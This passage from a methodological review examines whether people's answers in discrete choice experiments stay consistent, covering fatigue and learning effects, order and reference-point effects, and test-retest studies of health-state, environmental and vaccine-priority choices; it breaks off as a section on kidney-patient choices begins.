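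People also choose dominated options by mistake. Birnbaum gives the example of a person who, when asked such a question twice, changes her answer 18% of the time. If she never prefers the dominated option, she chooses it by mistake 10% of the time, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Regenwetter and colleagues' model doesn't allow for such mistakes, because it treats every choice as the person's true preference at that moment.

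Some failures are too common to be slips. *Risky decision making* studies a choice between two gambles:

- Gamble A: a 90% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $14 and a 5% chance of $12.
- Gamble C: an 85% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12.

A is better because, for any given amount, the chance of winning at least that much is never lower with A than with C and is sometimes higher. Many undergraduates choose C, perhaps because two of its three prizes are large. The researchers thought this might lead to a loop if people also compared A and C with B, which offers a 90% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12. It is easy to see that A is better than B and B is better than C, so people might get both right and still choose C over A. But after allowing for error, the researchers found that very few participants, if any, had circular preferences. Participants also chose the worse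 gamble much less often as the experiment went on.

In a typical choice experiment this check is easy to pass. Anyone who values every feature positively will pass apart from slips, whatever the weights are, so a pass says little about whether the weights are stable. (Researchers also use dominated options to screen out careless respondents, which is a separate use.)

### Whether any one set of weights fits every answer

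A much stricter test is whether any set of weights agrees with every choice a person made. Each answer puts a limit on the weights. Suppose someone chooses a patient with two more children over a patient with one more decade to live. If w₁ is her weight on a decade and w₂ her weight on a child, then 2w₂ > w₁. If she later chooses an extra decade over three extra children, then w₁ > 3w₂. No positive weights satisfy both conditions. Some negative weights do, such as w₁ = −2.5 and w₂ = −1, but they would mean that she prefers patients with less time to live and fewer children. If she also chooses a patient with one more decade and one more child over the other patient, then w₁ + w₂ > 0, and no weights satisfy all three conditions.

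These three questions can involve six different patients, so the answers may not form a loop. They contradict each other only if we assume that a decade and a child each carry the same weight in every question. A person can therefore fail the test because her weights changed, because she made a mistake, or because her preferences are steady but don't fit a weighted sum. For instance, she may care less about a second child than about the first.

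Fitting a pair of weights is a much stricter requirement than transitivity. *Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments* (Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with four products that differ on two features with two levels each. If someone compares all six pairs, there are 64 possible sets of answers. Of these, 24 fit some ranking of the products, but only 8 fit a pair of weights, one for each feature.

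They also simulated people who have fixed weights of 1 and −1 and answer according to the logit model. Only 27% of them passed with the standard amount of noise, and 55% passed with half as much. So even people who fit the researcher's model exactly often fail the test.

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a theorem that gives the chance that a person answering at random would pass. With two features, every pair of weights can be drawn as a direction on a circle, because only the weights' ratio and signs affect which patient scores higher. Each question divides the circle with a line through its center, and the weights on one side of the line favor one patient while those on the other side favor the other. N questions give N lines and 2N arcs, and each arc corresponds to one set of answers that some weights would produce. There are 2^N possible sets of answers, so the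 chance that random answers fit is 2N/2^N.

With d features, the general formula is:

chance of a fit = 2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)] / 2^N

Here C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N − 1. With 4 features and 8 questions, the sum in brackets is 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64, so 128 of the 256 possible sets of answers fit some weights, and random answers have a 50% chance of fitting. With 16 questions, the chance falls to 1.8%.

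| Number of answers | 2 features | 4 features | 8 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.3% | 50.0% | 100% |
| 12 | 0.6% | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| 16 | under 0.1% | 1.8% | 50.0% |
| 24 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 4.7% |

The formula assumes that no two questions involve the same trade-off. If two do, fewer sets of answers can fit. In the example with four products and six pairs, the formula gives 18.8%, but the true figure is 12.5% because the products in some pairs differ in exactly the same way.

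Many surveys have too few questions for this test to distinguish consistent answers from guesses. The Kenyan survey in the previous section had eight features and ten choices, not counting the repeated one. If we ignore the option of taking neither package, random answers to ten such questions would fit some set of weights about 98% of the time. With 4 features and 16 questions, a pass is good evidence that a person wasn't guessing, but a failure is still weak evidence that she was, because someone who departs from her usual answer 14% of the time will give her usual answer to all 16 questions only 9% of the time.

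Ribeiro and colleagues ran the test on four sets of survey data about carbon taxes, solar panels, flights and pizza. The respondents came from an Australian web panel, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of 32 or 33 versions of each survey, with about 50 people per version. A computer program checked whether any weights fitted all of a person's answers. As expected, fewer people passed when there were more questions or more options per question, because both add comparisons that the weights must fit.

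The share of people who passed also fell when the options had more features, although this effect was statistically clear only for carbon taxes and solar panels. More features should make passing easier, because each one gives the researcher another weight to adjust to fit the answers. The likely explanation for the drop is that people answer less consistently when they have more to read.

A perfect fit can come from a shortcut rather than from weighing every feature. Someone who always orders the cheapest pizza will pass the test, because a large weight on price explains every choice. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that some survey designs encourage such shortcuts, particularly designs in which the options in a question differ on every feature, so that one always has the lowest price. In their data, people were more likely to pass when the options differed on more features, though the effect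 was clear only for carbon taxes and solar panels. When the options differ on every feature, a respondent who would normally weigh price against toppings and delivery time might look only at price, which would make her answers more consistent but less informative about what she wants.

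## How answers change from the first question to the last

By the sixteenth question of a survey, a person has had some practice and may also be bored. Her answers can become more or less noisy while her weights stay the same, or the weights themselves can change. For example, if she clicks more carelessly but still thinks a decade of life is worth two children, the ratio between her weights is unchanged. The ratio does change if she stops looking at the number of children.

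Researchers usually interpret a fall in noise as learning and a rise as fatigue. Boredom also raises noise, and Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, say that nobody can separate the two in practice. Scheufele and Bennett (2010), in *Ordering effects and strategic response in discrete choice experiments*, distinguish two kinds of learning. In institutional learning, people get used to the questions and answer more accurately. In value learning, people discover what they want by practicing, so their weights can change. Scheufele and Bennett credit the idea of value learning to the economist Charles Plott.

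### How to tell noise from a change in weights

One test gives each position in the questionnaire its own scale while keeping the weights the same throughout:

ln( P(A) / P(B) ) = αₜ × D

D is again the difference in value between the two states, and αₜ is the scale at question t, set to 1 at the first question. A scale of 0.5 at question 12 would mean that the noise had doubled by then.

Another test is to fit separate weights at each question position. If every weight has halved by the last question, a doubling of the noise would explain the change, but noise alone can't explain a halving of only the weight on a child. Separate weights always fit the data at least as well as shared ones, so the researcher has to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. This test needs many people, because each person answers only one question at each position.

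Both tests work best if each person gets the questions in a different random order. If the most confusing questions always come last, the last answers will be noisier even if nobody is tired. Hess and colleagues doubt that most earlier studies of fatigue randomized the order. A survey can also ask the same questions in both halves. Carlsson and colleagues did this in a survey about chicken fillets and saw only limited signs of value learning.

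In *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, Bradley and Daly analyzed how 302 Stockholm commuters ranked nine versions of a bus service. They treated each ranking as a series of choices, first the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. The scale, which is lower when choices are noisier, fell from 1 at the first choice to 0.24 at the eighth. The order of these choices can't be randomized because people's favorites come first by definition, so the options being compared change along with position. When they assumed constant noise, having to change buses seemed about 0.6 times as bad as a 20% rise in fares, but it seemed slightly worse than the fare rise when they let the scale vary.

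### The Dutch train survey

The same paper contains the best-known evidence of fatigue, which Bradley and Daly published in a journal in 1994. For a study commissioned by the Dutch railways, 234 people made 2,929 choices between pairs of train services that differed in fare, travel time, number of transfers and comfort. Each person made about 13 choices. The first was a warm-up in which one service was clearly better, and the rest came in random order.

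Bradley and Daly set the scale at the second question to 1. It was 0.74 at the fifth question, 0.63 at the tenth, 0.37 at the twelfth and 0.24 from the fifteenth onwards. Someone who would choose the better of two services 88% of the time at the second question would choose it only 62% of the time from the fifteenth. If she answered the same comparison twice at that later level of noise, she would switch her answer 47% of the time, compared with 21% at the second question.

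The ratios between the weights barely changed. The estimated value of an hour's travel time was 11.60 guilders assuming constant noise and 11.56 allowing the scale to differ at every position. Bradley and Daly think the random order may have kept the ratios stable, but they still recommend asking no more than about ten comparisons.

They also report that separate weights at each question position didn't fit significantly better than one set of weights with a varying scale. But the improvement, 33 units of log-likelihood for 45 extra parameters, has a p-value of about 0.02 by the standard likelihood-ratio test. Although that test is only approximate when the same people answer repeatedly, the result is weak support for the claim that the weights didn't change.

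*Not bored yet*, which Daly wrote with two co-authors, later re-examined this finding and suggested that the survey's unusual design may have caused the fatigue. Each person compared the same nine train services throughout, so they kept seeing services they had already judged.

The design also has a selection problem. The interview software stopped once it could work out a person's full ranking, which took nearly everyone between 10 and 16 questions. The scale at question 15 therefore describes only the people who needed that many, and their answers may have been noisier from the start. When Bradley and Daly checked their method by replacing the real answers with simulated ones that had constant noise, the decline disappeared, but the simulated people were all equally noisy, so this check couldn't detect a selection effect. Selection can't explain the whole decline, however, because the scale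 had already fallen to 0.63 by the tenth question, which nearly everyone answered.

### Nine more samples

Hess and colleagues looked for fatigue in five travel surveys, which they divided into nine samples. People chose between options such as a slow free road and a fast toll road, or a cheap train and a safer one. Question order was random in all five surveys, though in the rail survey the questions stayed in three blocks. The table shows the basic logit model's estimates for eight of the samples.

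| Sample | People | Choices per person | Scale at the last question (first question = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll road, sample 1 | 1,563 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Atlanta toll road, sample 2 | 1,146 | 8 | 1.17 |
| Atlanta toll road, sample 3 | 1,110 | 8 | 1.23 |
| Rail time, cost and safety | 397 | 15 | 1.61 |
| Denmark, commuters | 472 | up to 8 | 1.21 |
| Denmark, other travelers | 1,725 | up to 8 | 0.61 |
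| Sydney, commuters | 237 | 16 | 1.34 |
| Sydney, other travelers | 205 | 16 | 1.09 |

The ninth sample was 304 commuters in another Australian city, who each made 16 choices. Hess and colleagues found no fatigue there either, and possibly some learning.

The Danish non-commuters are the only sample in the table whose scale was lower at the end. It fell to 0.35 at the second question and then partly recovered. Hess and colleagues traced this to the first question, where an unusually large share of people chose the option on the left. Travel time had no statistically significant effect on choices at that question. Scale measures how predictable answers are, so a habit of choosing the left-hand option made it high even though people were paying little attention to the content.

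Most of the estimates in the table are imprecise. Only those for the second and third Atlanta samples and the Danish non-commuters differ significantly from 1. The 95% confidence interval for the Sydney commuters runs from about 0.96 to 1.72, which is consistent with a moderate change in noise but not with a fall to 0.24. Surveys with eight questions can't show what happens after the twelfth, where Bradley and Daly saw the steepest decline. The evidence against fatigue at that stage comes from the four samples with 15 or 16 questions, which included 1,143 people.

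The weights changed more from question to question than the noise did. In eight of the nine samples, a model with separate weights for each question position fitted significantly better than one with a single set of weights and a varying scale. Most of these changes had no clear direction, but some did. In the third Atlanta sample, drivers became more sensitive to tolls and travel time as they answered more questions. In the rail survey, people became more sensitive to time, cost and safety, by different amounts.

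Hess and colleagues found that letting the scale vary from question to question made almost no difference to willingness to pay. The value of an hour went from $11.45 to $11.44 in the first Atlanta sample, and from 55.5 to 53.4 crowns among Danish commuters. But these calculations assume that the ratios between the weights stay the same from the first question to the last. When they estimated the weights separately at each question, willingness to pay was stable in some samples and changed substantially in others.

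### Why other surveys disagree

Results from other studies vary. Among those that Hess and colleagues cite, Adamowicz and others (1998) found neither learning nor fatigue over eight questions. Holmes and Boyle (2005) asked four questions and found less noise in answers to the fourth than to the first. Phillips, Johnson and Maddala (2002) asked 12 and found more noise in the second half. Caussade and others (2005) found learning over the first nine questions and fatigue after that.

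Some of these results are compatible, because noise may fall over the first few questions and rise later. A four-question survey would then show only learning, while a 16-question survey might show learning, fatigue or no overall change, depending on how the researcher divides up the questions. Bech, Kjaer and Lauridsen (2010) gave different people different numbers of questions. Compared with people who answered five questions, those who answered nine gave less noisy answers and those who answered 17 gave slightly noisier ones. This fits early learning and later fatigue, but the rise in noise was far smaller than in the Dutch train survey.

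The way people take the survey may also matter. According to Hess and colleagues, Savage and Waldman (2008) compared online and mail respondents and found that answer quality declined only among those online. Hess and colleagues saw no obvious link between the method of data collection and the results in their own five surveys, none of which was done by mail.

How certain people say they are is not a reliable sign of whether noise is falling. In a 2010 study by Roy Brouwer and others, people made five choices and said how certain they were about each. They reported more certainty as they went on, but the researchers found no significant change in the weights or the noise. With only five questions, a small change would have been hard to detect. People may also become more confident about answering without becoming more consistent.

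### When people change in different ways

The tests described so far usually assume that everyone has the same weights and that everyone's noise changes by the same amount. If either assumption is wrong, a change in noise can look like a change in weights.

Suppose half of the respondents give a weight of 2 to a decade of life and 0.5 to a child, the other half do the opposite, and the options in each question differ in only one of these features. At first, fitting a single pair of weights to everyone's answers gives 1.1 for both, so a decade seems to be worth one child. Then the people who care more about children get tired. Their answers become twice as noisy, which halves their weights to 0.25 for a decade and 1 for a child. The fitted weights are now 0.95 and 0.74, so a decade seems to be worth 1.3 children, even though nobody has changed their mind about how the two compare.

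A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and treat a split in people's preferences as noise. Suppose everyone starts with weights of 1.5 for both features. Half of them then move to 2.5 for a decade and 0.5 for a child, and the other half move to 0.5 and 2.5. Both fitted weights fall to 1.2, so the researcher will conclude that people have become noisier.

In *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited*, Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014) show that the size of the measured learning and fatigue effects can depend on whether the model allows people to differ in their weights and their noise. They argue that this helps to explain why the evidence is so mixed. Two researchers using different models could reach different conclusions from the same answers.

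Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, also allowed people to differ in how they change. They analyzed interviews with 624 adults in Ireland and Northern Ireland about rare fish in Lough Melvin, a lake on the border. Each person made 16 choices between two conservation plans and doing nothing, which would let all five kinds of fish die out. They compared the first eight questions, the next four and the last four, a division they chose because it generally improved fit the most. Choosing the division this way makes it more likely that some of the changes they found are due to chance.

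In a model that assumed everyone's noise changed in the same way, the scale in the last four questions was 0.88 times the scale in the middle four, a small but significant sign of fatigue. A model that sorted people into types fitted much better. In this second model, about two-thirds of people kept the same weights and noise level throughout. The rest split about equally between people whose weights changed and people whose noise changed.

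Campbell and colleagues describe most of the people who changed as showing both "learning", meaning that their early answers differed from their middle ones, and "fatigue", meaning that their late answers did. But among people whose noise changed, the early answers were much less noisy than the middle ones, which is the opposite of what learning should produce. Their late answers also seemed less noisy than the middle ones, although this estimate was too imprecise to rely on in the best-fitting model. The researchers suggest that some people may have lost confidence in the survey early on and that some may still have been learning at the end.

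The people whose weights changed became very sensitive to cost in the last four questions. With their late weights, they would choose the cheaper of two otherwise identical plans more than 99% of the time if the difference were €10. Their weight on saving fish was no longer distinguishable from zero. They may have adopted a simple rule, such as choosing the cheaper plan, perhaps because they were tired.

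Most people's answers were stable, but the minority whose answers changed affected the estimates. People would typically pay about €25 to save one kind of fish according to the model without learning or fatigue, and about €40 according to the model that allowed for both. The second model also gave far fewer people a negative value for saving fish, which the researchers consider a point in its favor.

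### Earlier questions as reference points

Answers can also depend on what earlier questions contained. Someone willing to pay $100 to protect a nature reserve may refuse that price if an earlier question offered similar protection for $50, because $100 now looks like a bad deal. She may accept it if the earlier price was $300, so her answers can differ even when she isn't being careless.

In *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies*, Day, Bateman and colleagues (2012) distinguish effects of a question's position from effects of the questions before it. They tested for both in a large experiment on improving tap water and found robust evidence of order effects. Showing people the choices in advance changed the pattern of these effects but didn't eliminate them. Day and Pinto Prades, in *Ordering anomalies in choice experiments*, also found that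 answers depend on the particular sequence of questions as well as on each question's position.

Scheufele and Bennett surveyed Sydney members of an internet panel about a coastal reserve in New South Wales to study how people respond to such a sequence. Each of the four questions offered a choice between paying nothing and paying a price between $50 and $300 for a plan to preserve the land. The researchers classified each price as the lowest so far, the highest so far or in between.

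Scheufele and Bennett found that the order of the prices affected people's choices. But people didn't always reject prices above the lowest they had seen for similar protection, as they would if they assumed the government could always deliver at that lowest price. They may have weighed the saving against the risk that the cheap plan would never happen, or judged each plan as a good or bad deal compared with earlier ones. Scheufele and Bennett also found some evidence of strategic learning, meaning that people learned to take advantage of the order as they went on. This can change the fitted weight on price even if the person values the reserve as much as before.

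Reference points don't seem to matter in every kind of survey. In Spicer and colleagues' experiments with gambles, for instance, the order of the questions didn't affect how often people's answers matched. Perhaps a good price for one gamble is no guide to what another should offer, whereas people who see two prices for protecting the same reserve wonder why anyone should pay the higher one.

Random order stops any particular question from always following a cheap or an expensive one. But each answer can still depend on the questions before it, so part of the reference effect looks like noise. Only the first answer is free of this influence, and Carlsson and colleagues found that the first two answers were the noisiest. Avoiding reference points therefore means relying on answers from people who are still getting used to the task. *Ordering effects in discrete choice experiments* (2024) is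 a systematic review of the literature across several fields and is also a chapter of Boxebeld's thesis *Discrete and Portfolio Choice Experiments* (2025).

### Surveys with hundreds of questions

Nearly all of these studies stop at 16 or 17 questions. Hess and colleagues mention one exception, a 96-question experiment by Brazell and Louviere (1996), in which noise fell at first and then rose.

Extending the trends from shorter surveys gives implausible results. In the Dutch train survey, the scale halved about every six or seven questions. If this continued, someone who gets a comparison "right" 88% of the time at the start would do so only about half the time by question 50. But Spicer and colleagues' participants became more consistent over 200 choices, though they saw the same 50 pairs of gambles four times and played one choice for real money. People who face hundreds of new comparisons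 with nothing at stake might do much worse.

Long surveys can also shift answers in one direction. Berenbon, McHugh and Anyidoho (2024), in *Bias in job analysis survey ratings attributed to order effects*, studied a survey in which people rated the tasks that make up a job, for example by importance. The blocks of questions came in random order, and people rated later tasks lower on average, whether they finished the survey or gave up partway. If someone rates everything lower by the same amount, her pairwise comparisons won't change, because they depend only on differences in value. But lower ratings could also mean that she is thinking less about each task, which might change her comparisons.

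A researcher could split several hundred questions into sessions on different days, as Boerstler and colleagues did with choices between kidney patients. This lets people rest, but it also gives them time to change their minds, so the effect of a question's position is mixed with the effect of time passing.

Measuring the scale at each position would detect growing carelessness in a long survey, but it could miss a switch to a simpler rule. After 100 questions about kidney patients, someone might start choosing whoever has more years to gain and ignore everything else. Her answers would become more predictable and the scale would probably rise, just as it would if she were learning. To find out which had happened, the researcher would have to check whether her weight on children had fallen to zero between the early and late questions.

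## Comparisons of health states and other concrete outcomes repeated weeks or years later

In a health-state comparison, a person reads two descriptions of someone's health and says which is better. One might mention moderate pain but no trouble walking, and the other slight pain but severe trouble walking. These comparisons are a good test of whether judgments last, because each description is short and contains everything the respondent is meant to consider. Someone who sees the same pair a month later is judging the same thing, whereas their answer to a question about a tax cut could change because the economy has changed. A gap of several weeks also gives people time to forget their first answer.

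### Four retests of health states

In *Test-Retest Reliability of Discrete Choice Experiment for Valuations of QLU-C10D Health States*, Gamper, Holzner and colleagues (2018) had members of online panels in Germany and France make 16 choices between health states, then answer again four to six weeks later. The states had 11 features with four levels each. The QLU-C10D is a questionnaire for valuing the health of cancer patients.

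In *Test-Retest Reliability of EQ-5D-5L Valuation Techniques* (2018), Purba, Hunfeld and colleagues interviewed people in Indonesia face to face and sent the same interviewer back after two weeks. Each person compared seven pairs of EQ-5D-5L states. In *Discrete choice experiment with duration versus time trade-off* (2022), Xie, Wu and Chen also interviewed people in China twice, two weeks apart. Their ten pairs came from the SF-6Dv2, another general health questionnaire, and each option also specified how long the person would live.

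The Spanish study, *Test-Retest Reliability of EQ-5D-Y-3L Best-Worst Scaling Choices* (Xiong, Dalziel and colleagues, 2022), used a different kind of question. People saw one health state at a time, described by five features such as pain and mobility, and picked the best and worst of the five. They repeated the survey about three days later.

| Sample | People | Questions | Time between surveys | Same answer | Kappa |
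|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 300 | 16 pairs | 4–6 weeks | 80.2% | 0.61 |
| France | 305 | 16 pairs | 4–6 weeks | 70.6% | 0.41 |
| Indonesia | 226 | 7 pairs | 2 weeks | 72.5% | about 0.45 or less |
| China | 162 | 10 pairs | 2 weeks | 76.4% | 0.53 |
| Spain, adults | 470 | 13–14 states | 3 days | 57% (best), 53% (worst) | 0.46 (best), 0.41 (worst) |
| Spain, ages 11–17 | 323 | 13–14 states | 3 days | 57% (best), 51% (worst) | 0.46 (best), 0.39 (worst) |

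The Indonesian kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is calculated from the 72.5%. The calculation assumes that each option was about as popular in the second survey as in the first, so that chance agreement was at least 50%.

People answered the same questionnaire more consistently in Germany than in France. If each person's answers are independent draws, about 11% of the German answers and 18% of the French ones differed from the person's usual choice. The gap in kappa between the two countries is wider than the gap between the Indonesian and Chinese studies, which used different questionnaires. A modest difference in kappa between two studies is therefore weak evidence that people answer more consistently on one topic than on another.

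The Spanish answers matched less often even though only three days had passed. With five options, chance agreement is about 20%, which explains part of the lower percentage but not the lower kappa. Near ties may explain some of the rest, because each of the five features has only three levels. At least two features therefore always share a level, and a person may have to decide whether "no problems walking" is better than "no problems washing". People who took longer over the first survey were more consistent. The 11- and 12-year-olds were about as consistent as older adolescents. Fewer than half of the original adults and about a third of the adolescents completed the second survey, and if the more careful ones were more likely to return, the agreement figures are too high.

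Liebe and colleagues summarize some earlier retests in health economics. Ryan and others (2006) asked 47 older people in Britain to choose between outcomes of social care, and 82% of answers matched after 11 to 60 days, with a kappa of 0.64. Skjoldborg and others (2009) interviewed Danish patients with rheumatoid arthritis three times about drugs for the disease. The share of matching answers was 76% in the second interview and 87% in the third, perhaps because the patients were getting used to the questions.

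The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health people lose to each disease, relies on similar comparisons. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* explains that people surveyed in nine countries and online read pairs of descriptions, each 35 words or fewer, and picked the healthier option. Researchers turn the answers into disability weights, which run from 0 for no health loss to 1 for death. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* covers four of the nine countries. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, a later study with a similar method, reports "substantial" test-retest reliability for its paired comparisons. People may find it easier to say who is healthier than which state they would prefer, because the first question leaves less room for personal taste.

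### Wind farms, apples and waste water

Environmental economists have waited longer before repeating their questions. Liebe and colleagues interviewed 172 people in central Germany about wind power in 2008 and again 11 months later. Each person chose five times among three programs that differed in turbine height, distance from houses, harm to a bird of prey called the red kite, and other features. One program cost nothing, and the others added a surcharge to the electricity bill. People made the same choice both times in only 59% of cases, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.38. The financial crisis began between the two surveys, but people who said it had affected them were no more likely than others to change their answers.

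Brouwer and colleagues surveyed people about Swiss waste water three times, and 131 of the original 1,000 respondents took part every time. Their answers matched 62.5% of the time after six months and 58.9% of the time after two years. Kappa is about 0.38 at six months and 0.30 at two years, assuming that people who didn't choose "no change" split evenly between the two plans. When the researchers repeated a question within the original survey, about 80% of answers matched, although memory probably helped.

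Agreement was less than four percentage points lower after two years than after six months. If people were gradually changing their minds, it should have kept falling as the interval grew, so most of the changes at six months were probably noise or passing influences. Over the first six months, people were also more likely to repeat an answer when the options differed more, as the choice model predicts, but this effect had disappeared after two years.

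People might answer more consistently if they had to buy what they chose. In *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*, Mørkbak and Olsen (2014) invited 25 people in Copenhagen to choose between bags of apples. Each of the 12 questions offered two bags at different prices and a standard cheap bag. The researchers drew one question at random, and everyone had to buy the bag they had chosen for that question, using a voucher worth 45 kroner. Two weeks later, 78.7% of answers matched the original ones, with a kappa of 0.62.

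That is close to the German result for health states, where the choices had no real consequences. Mørkbak and Olsen didn't run a version with imaginary purchases, so their experiment can't show whether spending real money made people more consistent. It suggests that people judge their own consistency poorly, since only 8% thought they had changed any choices but 72% had changed at least one.

### How answers can change while the weights stay put

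Changed answers affect the group's weights only if more people switch one way than the other. Suppose 1,000 people are surveyed twice, and each has a 73.1% chance each time of choosing state A over state B, which corresponds to a weight of 1 if the states differ by one unit of one feature. About 197 people will switch from A to B and about 197 from B to A. Although about 39% of people change their answer, A's share will typically change by only about two percentage points and the fitted weight by about 0.1.

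If 100 people who chose A switch to B and nobody else changes, 90% of answers still match, but A's share falls from 73.1% to 63.1% and the fitted weight falls from 1 to 0.54. A few people switching in the same direction can change the weights far more than many people switching in both directions.

In the wind power survey, an example of the first case, 355 of 860 answers changed, but each program's share of the answers changed by less than three percentage points because many of the changes offset each other. Sixty-nine answers changed from program A to program B and 51 from B to A, while 73 changed from B to C and 68 from C to B. In Spain, 43% of the adults' "best" choices and 47% of their "worst" choices changed, but their answers implied that pain was 1.42 times as important as being worried, sad or unhappy in the first survey and 1.40 times in the second.

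Gamper and colleagues found that more consistent people don't always give more stable values. Germans changed fewer of their answers than the French, but the average value of a health state moved more in Germany (0.08) than in France (0.05), on a scale where full health is 1 and dead is 0. The values from the two surveys still agreed well, with intraclass correlations above 0.79 (identical sets would score 1). But Gamper and colleagues warn that researchers should take these shifts into account when deciding how large a difference in health matters to patients.

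The Indonesian weights were less stable. Purba and colleagues found that the relative importance of the five dimensions of health changed between surveys. In China, the rank order of the dimensions was fairly stable, but Xie and colleagues say that a larger sample is needed to investigate differences in the estimated values.

For wind power, Liebe and colleagues found that one set of weights fitted both surveys significantly worse than separate sets, even when the scale could differ between surveys. Yet most of the separate weights differ by little more than their margins of error. The combined model may have fitted worse because people's general support for the two programs that restrict wind power changed between surveys, even if those changes cancelled out. This could explain why the combined model's estimate of how much people vary in that support is 2.9, below the estimates of 3.8 and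 4.5 from the separate surveys. Only one of eight estimates of willingness to pay changed significantly. The amount people would pay to move turbines from 750 to 1,500 meters away fell from €1.90 to €0.93 a month.

Liebe and colleagues also report that answers were slightly less noisy the second time, but allowing for this improved the log-likelihood by only 0.18, which is well within what chance would produce.

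Stable group weights may be enough for a health service that wants an average value for the population. But they are poor evidence that individuals have stable views, because a thousand people who answered by tossing coins would also split about evenly in both surveys.

### Vaccine priorities before and during lockdown

People's weights can also change in response to events. In December 2019, just before news of the coronavirus spread, people in Flanders took a survey in which they chose between vaccination programs competing for public money. The programs differed in how many deaths and illnesses they would prevent, whether they could eradicate the disease, and how certain scientists were that the vaccine worked, among other features. *Stability of Stated Preferences* (Luyten and Kessels, 2023) describes a repeat of the survey in April 2020, during Belgium's first lockdown.

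Among the 612 people who completed both surveys and passed the quality checks, the weight on deaths fell while most other weights stayed about the same. Preventing one death counted for as much as preventing about 11 cases of lifelong illness before the pandemic, and about seven during the lockdown. Luyten and Kessels had expected people to care more about deaths in an emergency. They speculate that the daily death toll in the news may have made people less sensitive.

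More noise can't explain this result, because it would have lowered all the weights in proportion. But everyone lived through the pandemic, so there was no comparison group to show how much the weights would have changed without it. Luyten and Kessels consider the changes small given what had happened. They also cite three earlier studies that found stable preferences after a hot, dry summer, the 2008 economic crisis and the first wave of COVID-19.

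### Choices compared with numbers

Researchers can also ask people to put a number on a health state. In a time trade-off, a person imagines living ten years in that state and says how many years in full health would be just as good. If she says seven, the state has a value of 0.7.

The Indonesian and Chinese studies used both methods with the same people and the same two-week interval, and the Chinese study randomized which method came first. These studies come closest to a controlled comparison, although the tasks differed in more than the form of the answer. For example, the options in the Chinese choice task included different lengths of life.

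Purba and colleagues conclude that the numerical values were stable and the choices were not. The relative importance of the dimensions changed between surveys when estimated from the choices, but not when estimated from the numerical values. The average value of a state rose by 0.042, and only 4 of the 86 states had a significantly different average in the second survey. However, 226 people valued ten states each, which is only about 26 values per state, so a moderate change in one state would have been easy to miss. Choices also give less information than numerical values, because they show which state a person thinks is better but not by how much. With seven choices per person and 20 weights to estimate (five dimensions with four steps each), some of the shift in the choice weights was probably noise.

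In China, people gave exactly the same number 59.3% of the time, compared with 76.4% for choices. The numbers still agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.958. That correlation is high partly because some states are much worse than others, and people easily reproduce large differences, so comparing it with the kappa of 0.53 does not show that numbers are nearly twice as reliable.

Suppose the numerical values have a standard deviation of 0.5 across all people and states. A correlation of 0.958 then implies a random error of about 0.10 in each value. Someone who chose by comparing two such values would give the same answer twice 63% of the time when the states were 0.1 apart and 96% of the time when they were 0.3 apart. The same judgments can therefore produce very reliable values and choices that change frequently.

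Brouwer and colleagues made a similar comparison with money. After the choices about waste water, they asked people for the most they would pay each year to reduce the environmental risk across Switzerland. Over two years, the average answer fell 18%, from 103 to 84 francs, while the amount implied by the choices fell 15%, from 103 to 87. Brouwer and colleagues call the stated amounts stable and the choice-based ones unstable because only the latter's decline was statistically significant. But the stated amounts fell slightly more and came from 69 people, compared with 131 for the choice-based ones.

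The direction of change in the choice-based estimates also depended on which respondents were counted. After six months, the estimates had fallen by 25% among the 131 people who completed all three surveys but risen by 33% in the larger group of 304 that included them. The stated amounts depended on the order of the questions. In the third survey, people who named an amount before making any choices said 157 francs on average, compared with 95 francs for those who made the choices first.

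### Choices compared with political opinions

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's opinions on political issues were unstable. He analyzed interviews in which the same Americans answered questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with 10 expected by chance, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.30.

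One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers, which wouldn't happen if opinions were changing gradually. Converse concluded that a small group had firm opinions on this issue and that everyone else had non-attitudes and answered as if by tossing a coin. He found that other issues fitted this description less closely.

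Answers about health states seem more stable than answers about political issues, with kappas between about 0.4 and 0.6 for pairs, but those people were asked again after weeks and Converse's after two years. The Swiss waste water survey also had a two-year interval, and its kappa was about 0.30, the same as for the political issues, even though its plans had specific prices and effects.

Converse's model, in which some people never change their answers and the rest guess, doesn't fit the wind power survey well. Under that model, 59% agreement would mean that about 38% of people never changed, so about 38% should have repeated their answers to all five questions. Only 20% did. If everyone had been equally consistent, the figure would have been 7%. People probably varied widely in consistency, with few perfectly stable or completely random.

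Converse's explanation for the political answers is also disputed. Christopher Achen argued in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that much of the instability came from vague questions, and that the underlying attitudes were far more stable than the answers. If he is right, concrete descriptions should make answers more stable, because they leave less room to read a question differently the second time.

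None of this is a controlled test of concreteness, because the political and environmental surveys differed in country, decade, topic and answer format. Choice experiments also often pair options of similar value, because those choices reveal more about the weights, but people change their answers to such pairs more often, however concrete the descriptions are. A controlled test would have the same people compare pairs of health states and pairs of political positions, repeat both after the same interval, and match the pairs on strength of preference.

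## Choices between kidney patients repeated over two weeks

Choosing between two kidney patients is as concrete as choosing between two health states, but it is also a moral choice about whom to help. Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people's answers to such questions stay the same over time. They recruited people through Prolific, an online survey panel, and asked them which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and people could complete up to ten sessions over two working weeks.

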